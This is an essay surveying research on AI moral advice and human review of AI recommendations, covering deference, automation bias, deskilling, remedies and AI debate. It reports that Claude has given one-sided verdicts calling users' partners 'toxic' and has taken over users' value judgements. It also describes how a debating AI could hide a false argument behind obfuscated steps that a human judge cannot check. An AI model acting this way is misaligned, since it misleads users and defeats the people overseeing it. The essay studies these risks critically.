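People often rate AI moral advice highly. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance. Scientific American reports that the researchers credited language models with human-level expertise in some respects, but that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus urged caution about such studies.

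Readers can judge whether moral advice is clear and considerate, but when they rate it as correct, they are mostly reporting that they agree with it. If they share a prejudice, they will give the highest ratings to advice that repeats it.

Style may also affect the ratings. *The Psychologist* describes an experiment by Eyal Aharoni and colleagues in which 286 people read ten pairs of moral evaluations, each pair with one by a person and one by an AI. They tended to rate the AI's evaluations as more virtuous, intelligent, trustworthy and rational. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, points out that university students wrote the human evaluations and attributes the AI's advantage to its way of writing.

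Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, found that people trust an adviser less when they know it is a machine rather than a human. They ran four studies at the University of Kent with 2,604 participants in total, and some of the dilemmas asked whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Participants also distrusted both human and AI advisers who gave utilitarian advice, which favours whatever produces the most good overall, and they expected AI to give it. Even participants who agreed with an AI's decision expected to disagree with it in future more often than with a human adviser.

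University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* quotes Everett as saying that trust depends on both the AI's accuracy and whether people are comfortable with its kind of moral reasoning. This need not conflict with the high ratings from Aharoni's participants, who did not know when they rated the answers that a machine had written some of them. People can admire an answer while distrusting its source. It matters more whether their distrust stops them from following the advice.

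### Advice that works on people who distrust it

Sebastian Krügel and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, found that an early version of ChatGPT sometimes argued for sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes against it. They showed people one answer or the other. Myers and Everett report that the advice changed how acceptable people found the sacrifice, and did so equally when it was labelled as a human adviser's. Participants also underestimated how much it had influenced them.

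ChatGPT has changed a great deal since then, and few people ever face a choice like whether to push a stranger off a footbridge. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used more ordinary dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds an online buyer who will pay $300. In the first of three experiments, 189 people in Britain read advice that supported either the selfish or the generous choice. GPT-4o had written all of it, but half the participants believed it came from a philosopher called Frederick Shields.

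Participants rated Shields as more reliable than the AI, and as more trustworthy when the advice was generous. Yet he influenced them no more than the AI did. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than people who read generous advice.

In the second experiment, 490 people first asked an AI for help with other problems. The researchers had told half of these AIs to give useless advice. One suggested daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant to a user whose teammates were not doing their share of a project. People rated the useless AI far lower, but when it later gave sensible-sounding advice about a moral dilemma, it changed their answers about as much as the good one did. Unlike Enoch's citizen, who defers because of his friend's record, these people seem to have largely ignored the AI's record.

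They might still have been responding to good reasons, which are worth considering whoever offers them. The third experiment tested this with 663 people, who answered a dilemma, read selfish advice and then answered again. The advice came in three versions:

- Some people read the original advice, with plausible reasons.
- Others read a bare recommendation, followed by a neutral description of the dilemma to make it equally long.
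- The rest read absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and resent a low price.

The bare recommendation made answers about 7 points more selfish, and adding plausible reasons made no significant difference. The absurd reasons instead made answers about 7 points more generous, though the researchers had not predicted this. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to each piece of advice if it seems good enough. They report that Krügel and colleagues (2026) also found that adding a justification made no difference.

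The experiment is good evidence that people do not need new reasons to change their answers, but weaker evidence that they stopped thinking. Everyone who read about the laptop already knew the main reason for selling it online, an extra $100, and the recommendation may have led some to give that reason more weight. The average answer also stayed on the generous side. Hills's account suggests a better test, in which researchers give people advice about the laptop and then ask them, without advice, about a car promised to a neighbour. People who had understood the reasons should be able to apply them to the car.

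Explanations did matter in another experiment. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), a study from the neuroscience laboratory of the Russian bank Sberbank, Venerina, Koch and colleagues gave 165 people 18 dilemmas about sacrificing some lives to save others. One group heard six actors on a video call agree on unpopular answers. A second heard unpopular answers from what they believed was an AI, and a third heard it add a sentence or two of philosophical justification. A control group heard no answers. The AI's explained answers influenced people about as much as the six actors did, and its unexplained ones influenced them less.

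Many people who agreed with the actors aloud wrote something different on their private forms. In that group, 56% of the spoken answers differed sharply from the written ones, compared with under 3% for either version of the AI. The researchers infer that the explained advice changed people's minds and might have a lasting effect, but they did not question anyone again. The "AI" was a set of recordings in a robotic voice, each group had only about 40 people, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the advice favoured saving more lives or refusing to do harm. The paper supports the modest conclusion that an explanation can make a machine's moral verdict more influential.

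The results of the two experiments may be compatible. Landes and colleagues kept all the advice the same length, while Venerina and colleagues compared a brief verdict with a fuller one. A fuller answer might sound more competent. If so, the detailed justifications that Erler and Müller want could make people defer more as well as help them check the advice.

This influence does not show that the advice was right. GPT-4o wrote both the selfish and the generous advice about the laptop, and each swayed people in its direction, though they cannot both be correct. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues report in the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and almost three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A system this persuasive can also persuade people of a wrong view. Someone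 who finds an AI's moral argument unusually convincing should therefore ask it to argue the opposite case before deciding.

### What people ask Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied what people ask for on their own, rather than how they respond to advice given to them in experiments. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work for Anthropic, which makes Claude.

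They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In the case of value judgements, they looked for users who delegated moral judgements, or their understanding of their own values, to the AI. They counted a case as mild if the user occasionally asked for the AI's opinion but kept the final say. It was moderate if the AI regularly decided what was right or wrong, as when a user asks to be told whether he is a good person. It was severe if the user handed over moral judgement systematically, for example by saying that he trusted only the AI's ethical guidance. The approximate rates were:

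| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

A rate of 1 in 2,100 means about 700 severe cases of delegated value judgement in that week's sample. The researchers use 100 million chatbot conversations a day as an illustration, and at that volume the same rate would produce about 48,000 severe cases a day. Other chatbots may have quite different rates.

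The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software. In the value-judgement cases, users asked whether they had been wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them. Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side, and users rarely objected.

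In *Against Moral Deference*, an essay in an undergraduate philosophy journal, Yang (2026) expects people to stay involved in moral decisions because a machine cannot bear responsibility for them. That may be a good reason, but it evidently did not stop the users who asked Claude for verdicts on their marriages.

The figures measure the potential for harm rather than actual harm. A woman who asks whether she was wrong to shout at her son may not be harmed by a firm answer if she agrees with it the next day. The researchers also looked for signs of actual distortion, such as a user's regret. They found signs of distorted actions in about 1 in 5,600 conversations, where users had typically sent messages written by Claude and regretted it. They found no signs of distorted value judgements, but this is weak reassurance, because they could see only one conversation at a time, and someone who has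 gradually adopted a chatbot's values might never notice.

The classification is also approximate. Another version of Claude rated the conversations, and over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. The scale has only four levels, so a rating within one level could still mark a moderate case as severe. The researchers published their instructions so that other companies could repeat the analysis, but outsiders cannot check the original conversations.

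People seemed to like these exchanges. In more than 500,000 conversations that users chose to rate between late 2024 and late 2025, the researchers found that those with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion got a higher share of approving ratings than average. Approval fell below average when there were signs that someone's value judgements or actions had actually been distorted. People who choose to rate a conversation may not be typical, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious answer. But the pattern poses a difficulty for Lara and Deckers's design, since users may prefer an adviser that gives them a verdict.

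It could also give companies a reason to build such advisers, because they train chatbots partly on what people prefer. Sharma and colleagues checked this with 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit answers that take over the user's judgement. They had Claude write up to 32 answers to each prompt and used a reward model to choose the best. This did not greatly change the share of answers that took over the user's judgement. On this evidence, ordinary training does not strongly push chatbots towards encouraging deference, but it doesn't discourage it either.

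The study's standard also differs from Enoch's. Sharma and colleagues ask whether a judgement is true to the user's own values. They accept that deference is not always harmful, but they treat an AI that replaces those values with its own as a risk, even when the aim is good. But a father who sincerely believes his daughter deserves a smaller inheritance because she is a woman would be most faithful to his values if he left his will unchanged. If he asks a chatbot whether the will is fair, questions about what matters to him may only lead him back to the same will. A plain "no", with reasons he can argue with, would give his daughter a better chance of a fair share.

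## How human review of AI advice works and fails

Banks, hospitals and public offices routinely use AI systems to recommend decisions. An employee then either accepts the recommendation or overrides it, which means deciding against it. Employees can catch the system's mistakes, but they can also override it when it is right, so human review sometimes makes decisions worse.

### The arithmetic of an override

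Suppose an AI system advises a bank to approve or refuse each loan. Let *a* be the probability that the advice is right. A reviewer overrides a share *s* of the wrong advice and a share *f* of the right advice. With only two options, overriding wrong advice always gives the right decision, and overriding right advice always gives the wrong one. After review, the share of right decisions is:

accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*s*

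Without review, accuracy is simply *a*. Review therefore helps only if the reviewer corrects more mistakes than she adds, which means that (1 − *a*)*s* must be larger than *af*, or:

*s*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

Suppose the AI's advice is right for 900 of 1,000 loans, and the reviewer overrides 40% of the wrong advice and 5% of the right advice. She corrects 40 mistakes but makes 45 new ones, so accuracy falls from 90% to 89.5%, even though she is eight times as likely to override wrong advice as right advice. To improve accuracy, she would have to be more than nine times as likely, because the advice is right nine times as often as it is wrong.

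More accurate systems are harder for a reviewer to improve on. If the advice is right 99% of the time, a reviewer improves the results only if they are more than 99 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a correct one. A reviewer who catches 40% of the mistakes would make the results worse overall by overriding more than about 4 in every 1,000 correct recommendations.

A reviewer who overrides the system whenever she disagrees with it replaces its accuracy with her own, so she helps only if she is better at the task than the system. A weaker reviewer can still help if she overrides the system only when she has relevant information that it lacks. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, but a psychologist knows that he has just broken his leg.

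The formula counts all mistakes equally, but a hospital would consider some worse than others. Suppose a system advises doctors whether to send each patient home or keep them overnight. A reviewer corrects 40 of its mistakes but makes 45 new ones, so she makes the decisions less accurate overall. The hospital should still retain her if all 40 corrections concern patients who were too ill to go home and each new mistake only keeps a patient in a ward for one unnecessary night.

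The formula also assumes that each decision has a right answer. In the invented maternity-unit case, a doctor might override the recommendation to close the unit because the model gave no weight to families' travel. She is objecting to the model's measure, so that measure cannot show whether she was right.

### What happens when people work with AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average the combination did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

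The result depended mainly on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one earlier study, which used the same design for both:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
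| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In the bird task, people must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 mistakes the AI made to raise accuracy from 73% to 90%. With the hotel reviews, they did barely better than chance and overruled good advice too often. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. This explanation fits the formula, but the experiments did not test it.

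Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, using 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier ones. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would do better than about 70% of people without it. But in the comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The gap was 0.35 standard deviations, compared with 0.23 in the older experiments.

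Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI alone, so the finding that human involvement lowers AI performance rests on a small part of the evidence. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the figures. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, though a second AI system checked more. The result therefore depends on AI work that people reviewed only lightly. The best reason to believe it is that it agrees with the 2024 analysis.

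Doctors also gained little from using a model that scored higher than they did. Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors written cases and let half of them use GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

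Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students fly a simulated aircraft, some with a computer that monitored the instruments. Students with the computer missed problems that it did not flag. They also followed its advice when instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

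Experts also follow wrong AI advice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced radiologists' accuracy fell much further, from 80% to 20%.

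Training in how to use AI may not be enough to protect people from its mistakes either. In a preprint on automation bias, Qazi and colleagues (2025) studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Those who got only sound advice from a language model scored about 85% on a set of cases, while those who got advice with deliberate mistakes in half the cases scored about 73%.

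*Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, suggests that one reason doctors may defer to an AI recommendation, even when their own opinion is better, is that the recommendation is easier to defend. A doctor who overrode the system before a failed transplant has to justify her decision, whereas she could have pointed to the system's recommendation if she had followed it. The paper adds that inexperienced doctors and those short of time are most at risk of deferring in this way.

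People can also rely too little on AI advice. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people who had watched a formula make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it forecast better than a person. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own opinions. The radiologists also treated the AI as an independent second opinion, although it had often picked up the same signs in the same X-ray.

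In the formula, automation bias lowers *s* and aversion raises *f*. Reviewers need a better way of telling good advice from bad, because a manager who simply tells them to be more sceptical is likely to raise both *s* and *f*. In the loan example, a reviewer who doubled her overrides of both kinds would correct 80 mistakes but add 90, which is worse than before.

### Whether reviewers lose their skill

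Reviewers can also lose an ability because a machine now exercises it, which is called deskilling. Suppose the bank's reviewer begins by catching half of the wrong advice while still overriding 5% of the right advice, which raises accuracy from 0.9 to 0.905. If years of approving recommendations leave her catching only 30% of the wrong advice, accuracy falls to 0.885, below the 0.9 the bank would get without her.

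The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. After that, the AI was on or off depending on the date. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors, all very experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

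The fall could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points, and it remained when the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. But nobody had randomly chosen which doctors would be exposed to the AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did nearly twice as many colonoscopies. Busier doctors or different patients could account for part of the fall. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone.

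The results with the AI switched on are a further reason for caution. In the later period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. If they had only become worse at working unaided, their rate with the AI should have been at least as high as their old one. Either they had begun to rely on a system that missed too many adenomas, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

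A Norwegian trial has since tested whether such a loss lasts. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

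| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

In the Norwegian study, the AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but neither they nor the experienced doctors were significantly better or worse afterwards than before. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower afterwards, with a plausible range from 24% lower to 12% higher. In the Polish study, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31%. Although the two measures differ, the Norwegian result is evidence against a lasting loss that large. It does not rule out a smaller one.

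Both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A driver may stop checking his mirrors while his reversing camera works and start again once it breaks. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' loss might likewise have been temporary. They also describe a study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline over three years, though the doctors may have improved with practice in that time. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

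Short experiments find clearer effects, but in people practising a skill, not experts. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had Americans solve fraction problems. About half of them could ask GPT-5, which had the answers. The researchers then took the AI away without warning and set three more problems. In the better controlled of two experiments, with 585 people, those who had used the AI solved 71% of these problems, and the others solved 77%.

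How people used the AI seemed to matter more than whether they had it. Those who said they had mainly asked for answers went on to solve 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the AI. People chose how to use it, so those who asked for answers may have been less motivated from the start, although all the groups had scored about the same on an earlier test.

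An experiment in which people work on fractions for fifteen minutes is weak evidence about a loan officer with twenty years' experience. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), which surveys such experiments, points out that they do not establish a lasting loss of skill, and that Karny and colleagues (2024) found no later loss. The experiments are more relevant to trainees. The transplant society's paper uses the word "never-skilling" for what happens to people who rely on AI before they have learned the job. If a bank lets AI handle the easy loans, in ten years it may have nobody who has learned to judge the hard ones.

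### Moral deskilling

The philosopher Shannon Vallor thinks something similar could happen to moral judgement. *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (Vallor, 2014) starts from Aristotle's view that people become wise and good through practice. They learn to be fair, for example, by making decisions that call for fairness and seeing how they turn out. If machines take over those decisions, people get less practice, and the skills that practical wisdom and good character depend on may weaken or never develop.

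Vallor compares this with what happened to machinists and artisans in the twentieth century, when automation made their practical knowledge less valuable. One of her subjects is automated weapons. Soldiers who have to decide whether to fire learn to notice things like a man holding up his trousers. If they only watch a system choose its targets, they may never learn this, and may then be unable to tell when the system should stop. Vallor thinks technology could instead improve people's moral skills, but that market and cultural forces are not pushing it that way.

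The argument is plausible, but hardly anyone has measured what it predicts. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) found 584 empirical papers, but only 21 concerned AI, and those relied overwhelmingly on self-reports. Self-reports would be especially weak evidence here, because someone who has become less sensitive to unfairness may not notice the change. For *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences between 2022 and 2025 and found none on deskilling of any kind.

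Researchers could test Vallor's claim directly. They could ask school heads to decide difficult exclusion cases and explain their reasons, give half of them an AI adviser for a year, and then ask all of them to decide new cases without it. If the claim is right, the heads who had the adviser should overlook more of what matters. Somebody would have to decide what matters, as in every test of moral competence, but parents and experienced heads could agree on many of the points.

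### When losing a skill is no loss

Some skills are not worth keeping. *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values*, an article on AI in science, notes that people have lost many cognitive skills over the centuries, including some they had before the printing press. Few people now regret that they cannot recite a long poem from memory or work out a square root by hand, and they spend the time they would have used for practice on other things.

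This reply works when the machine is reliable and always available, and when nobody needs the old skill to check it. A shopkeeper who cannot do long division can still see that £4,000 is the wrong price for a loaf of bread. But a doctor who can no longer recognise an adenoma cannot tell whether the AI has missed one, so a hospital that wants doctors to review the AI has a reason to preserve the skill. That reason would disappear if the AI were so good that nobody could usefully review it, although the hospital might still want doctors who could work when the AI was unavailable.

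The reply is weaker for moral skill because people use that skill in so many parts of their lives. A manager who lets software settle every dispute between her staff may lose some of the patience and attention she also needs with her children, when she cannot easily consult the software. This possibility is a reason to study whether moral deskilling happens, but it is not evidence that it does.

### Making reviewers think before they accept advice

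One remedy is to make reviewers think for themselves. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to make meals healthier by replacing the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice that was sometimes wrong. Some people saw the advice and an explanation straight away. Others had to decide first, wait, or click to ask for the advice. The researchers call these hurdles "cognitive forcing".

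People who faced a hurdle followed wrong advice less often than people who got the advice with an explanation, but still too often. They disliked the hurdles and rated the most effective designs worst. The hurdles helped people who enjoy hard thinking most, though they perhaps needed them least. How much the added time matters depends on the work. A 30-second wait matters little to a board that is closing a maternity unit, but a reviewer with 120 cases a day would lose an hour.

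Deciding first can also make people cling to their own answers. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who had to record a provisional opinion before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right, and found its advice less useful. They took no longer to do the task. Deciding first raises both *s* and *f* in the formula, so it helps only where reviewers have been accepting too much of the AI's advice.

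Selin Everett and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, compared the two orders with 70 clinicians. The clinician and a language model each gave a diagnosis, and the model then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians who saw the model's opinion first averaged 85%, and those who gave theirs first averaged 82%, a difference that was not significant. Clinicians without the model scored 75%, and the model alone scored 90%. Both groups gained far more than the doctors in Goh's experiment, so showing clinicians where they and the model disagree may matter more than which opinion comes first. But the two experiments used different systems and cases, so the comparison is only suggestive.

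Questions are another way to make people think. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry et al., 2023), 204 people judged whether short arguments were logically sound. They did better when the AI framed its explanation as a question than when it told them what was wrong. A loan system could show the reviewer the question "Does this income include the bonus?" instead of stating that the applicant earns too little. Such a question is useful only if the reviewer can find the answer, and a reviewer who sees the same one fifty times a day will stop reading it.

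Pilot studies have also tried exercises for people who oversee AI. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025) reports that participants connected their moral judgements with their own experience. Doing so might give them some of the practice Vallor thinks people will miss out on, but the paper does not show that they later caught more bad advice.

### Advice that argues both sides

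An adviser can also argue for each option. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si and colleagues (2024) had people check factual claims. When a model explained its verdict and was wrong, people tended to believe it. When the model argued both for and against a claim, people were misled less often but did no better overall than people with a search engine. Hearing both sides also deprives people of good advice if the model would usually have been right.

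Written arguments may not be enough to help people answer a hard question. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish and colleagues (2022) gave readers a long text, too little time to read it properly, and a human-written argument for each of two answers. The arguments did not improve the readers' accuracy.

AI advice may be more useful when it argues against the mistake a person is likely to make. In an experiment with 628 people, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) had an AI predict which answer a person would probably choose and explain why its own answer was better. People who got these explanations made decisions as good as those of people who got ordinary ones while both had the AI, and did better than them later without it. This is one of the few remedies shown to improve people's skill as well as their decisions. However, the system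 must be able to predict how people go wrong, and it would have few past cases to learn from for a rare decision such as closing a hospital unit.

*AutoAnalysis* also found larger gains for people whose AI gave an explanation, although the 2024 analysis had found no such effect. Papers that tested explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways, so this finding does not settle whether explanations help.

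### Sending reviewers fewer cases

Reviewers help most when they check the advice that is most likely to be wrong. Under Chow's rule, a system refers cases to a person when its confidence is too low. Suppose the bank's system is confident about 800 of its 1,000 loans, and its advice is correct on 784 of them. It is unsure about the other 200, and its advice is correct on 116. The total is still 900 correct, as before. If the reviewer sees only the 200 uncertain loans, and still overrides 40% of the wrong advice and 5% of the right advice, she corrects about 34 mistakes and adds about 6. Accuracy rises from 0.9 to about 0.928, whereas it fell to 0.895 when she checked every loan.

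She may do worse on the uncertain loans, because they may be hard for her as well as for the system. But she needs a ratio of only about 1.4 on these loans, compared with 49 on the confident ones, so she has more room for error. She also has more time for each. Wood and Rebera argue that judgement is a finite resource, and a reviewer who has spent the morning approving 400 obvious loans will have less of it left for a difficult one in the afternoon.

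Good evidence from breast screening supports sorting cases between AI and doctors. *Enhancing the Reliability and Accuracy of AI-Enabled Diagnosis via Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinicians* (Dvijotham et al., 2023) describes a system that learns from past cases when to rely on an AI and when to ask a doctor. On old British X-rays, it would have cut false alarms by 25% without missing more cancers, and reduced the doctors' work by 66%. Because the test used old records, it cannot show how doctors would behave if they saw only the cases that were hard for the AI.

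Lång and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised trial in Sweden with about 80,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read every X-ray, as is normal. In the AI group, the system scored each X-ray for risk, and two radiologists read those with the highest scores while one read the rest. Radiologists detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with 5.1 in the control group, and had 44% less reading to do. They also saw the AI's scores and marks, so sorting alone may not explain the gain. A radiologist still looked at every X-ray, which protected women whose cancer the AI had scored as low risk. A bank that sends its reviewer only the uncertain loans lacks that protection, because the reviewer never sees the AI's 16 confident mistakes.

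The other way to use people less often is to give them a different part of the job. In breast screening, for example, AI could look for tumours and a doctor could decide with the patient what to do about them. Only three of the 106 experiments in the earlier analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues fixed such a division in advance, too few to be sure of a benefit. Their 2026 analysis found significantly better results where people and AI divided the work, but it compared different experiments, so it cannot show that the division was the cause.

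### Practice without the machine

The transplant society also recommends periodic "AI-off" practice to keep doctors able to work unaided. Airlines have faced the same problem for longer. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots could still fly by hand, even though they rarely did. They had more trouble with mental tasks that the computers normally handled, such as tracking their position without a map display or noticing that an instrument had failed. Practice for reviewers should therefore include working out the answer themselves, not just operating the equipment.

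Turning the AI off occasionally may not be enough to preserve doctors' skill. The Polish doctors did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI after it arrived, so if they did lose skill, it was despite plenty of practice. Such practice can also be worse for patients. Inexperienced doctors in Norway found a polyp in about 8 more of every 100 patients when the AI was on. If that difference was due to the AI, a trainee who turns it off to practise will miss polyps that it would have marked.

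Hospitals could avoid this by having doctors practise on recordings. They could also slip old cases with known answers into the day's work, as airports do when they show X-ray screeners images of weapons that are not in any bag. Some of these cases would come with wrong advice, so reviewers could practise catching errors that are otherwise rare. Their employer could also use the results to estimate *s* and *f* instead of assuming that review works. Staff may feel tricked, so the employer should tell them about the test cases beforehand and use the results for training, not punishment.

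### When the adviser knows more than the reviewer

All these remedies assume that the reviewer could recognise a mistake if she looked hard enough. Wood and Rebera point out that a person may be unable to intervene even when a system requires her approval, because she does not understand the system or cannot keep up with it. Nobody can check trades that a computer makes in thousandths of a second. A town councillor could not check a new flood-forecasting method that only a few specialists understood, even if she had a week to do it.

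*AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. The judge does not need to be able to find the flaw in an argument, because the opposing system has an incentive to point it out. The proposal depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose.

Researchers usually test human review by hiding a text from the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023), skilled human debaters argued about questions on a long story that the judges could not read, though the debaters could show them short quotations. Judges who heard a debate were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% for judges who questioned a single adviser who might be defending the wrong answer.

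*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) repeated this with language models as the debaters. Human judges got 88% of the questions right after a debate, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor any arguments. The judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, for example by generating several versions of an argument and keeping the one that a model rated most convincing. This is encouraging, because a persuasive adviser is dangerous when nobody argues against it. But quotations from the story are very strong evidence, and the software showed judges which ones were genuine, whereas many real disputes have no evidence that is so easy to check.

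The evidence for debate is less clear when the judge lacks ability rather than access to a text. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024), weaker models judged stronger ones on several kinds of question, including mathematics and logic. Debate always worked better than a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. But compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, and the results on other questions were mixed. Since the judges were models, people might have done better or worse.

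In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge disputed claims about COVID-19 on which they already had opinions. Hearing two AIs debate made them about 10% more accurate than consulting one AI. The gain was about 15% for people with mainstream views and about 5% for sceptics, who had more to correct.

Barnes and Christiano described the most serious difficulty in *Debate Update: Obfuscated Arguments Problem* (2020). A debater can build a false argument with so many steps that the opponent knows it must be wrong somewhere but cannot say where. The judge then hears one side give a long, detailed case and the other insist, without proof, that it contains a mistake. She cannot tell the false argument from a sound one of the same length.

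The invented health board could ask two AI systems to argue for and against closing the maternity unit. If one argument was that the forecast relied on data from hospitals whose patients mostly lived nearby, members could ask for the list of hospitals and check a map. If the dispute depended on a statistical adjustment that no member could follow, they would have to choose which system to trust.

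## Who answers for a decision made on AI advice

Suppose the invented health board closes the maternity unit on the model's advice, and a baby comes to harm on the way to the larger hospital. When the parents ask who decided, the company that built the model says it had warned customers about rural areas. The doctor who reviewed the recommendation says she had no way to check the forecast, and the board members say they relied on her and on the model. All of this may be true, but the parents still have nobody who will answer for the decision.

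Answering for a decision can mean explaining it, paying for any harm it causes or accepting blame. Payment is the easiest to arrange, because an insurer can compensate the people harmed even if nobody did anything wrong. Blame is harder to place, since it is fair only if the person could have acted differently.

### The responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed. If a lawnmower loses its blade, people blame the manufacturer, because it could have tightened the bolt. But a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory follows patterns that nobody wrote or can fully predict. Matthias thought its makers and users therefore have too little control over it to be fairly blamed.

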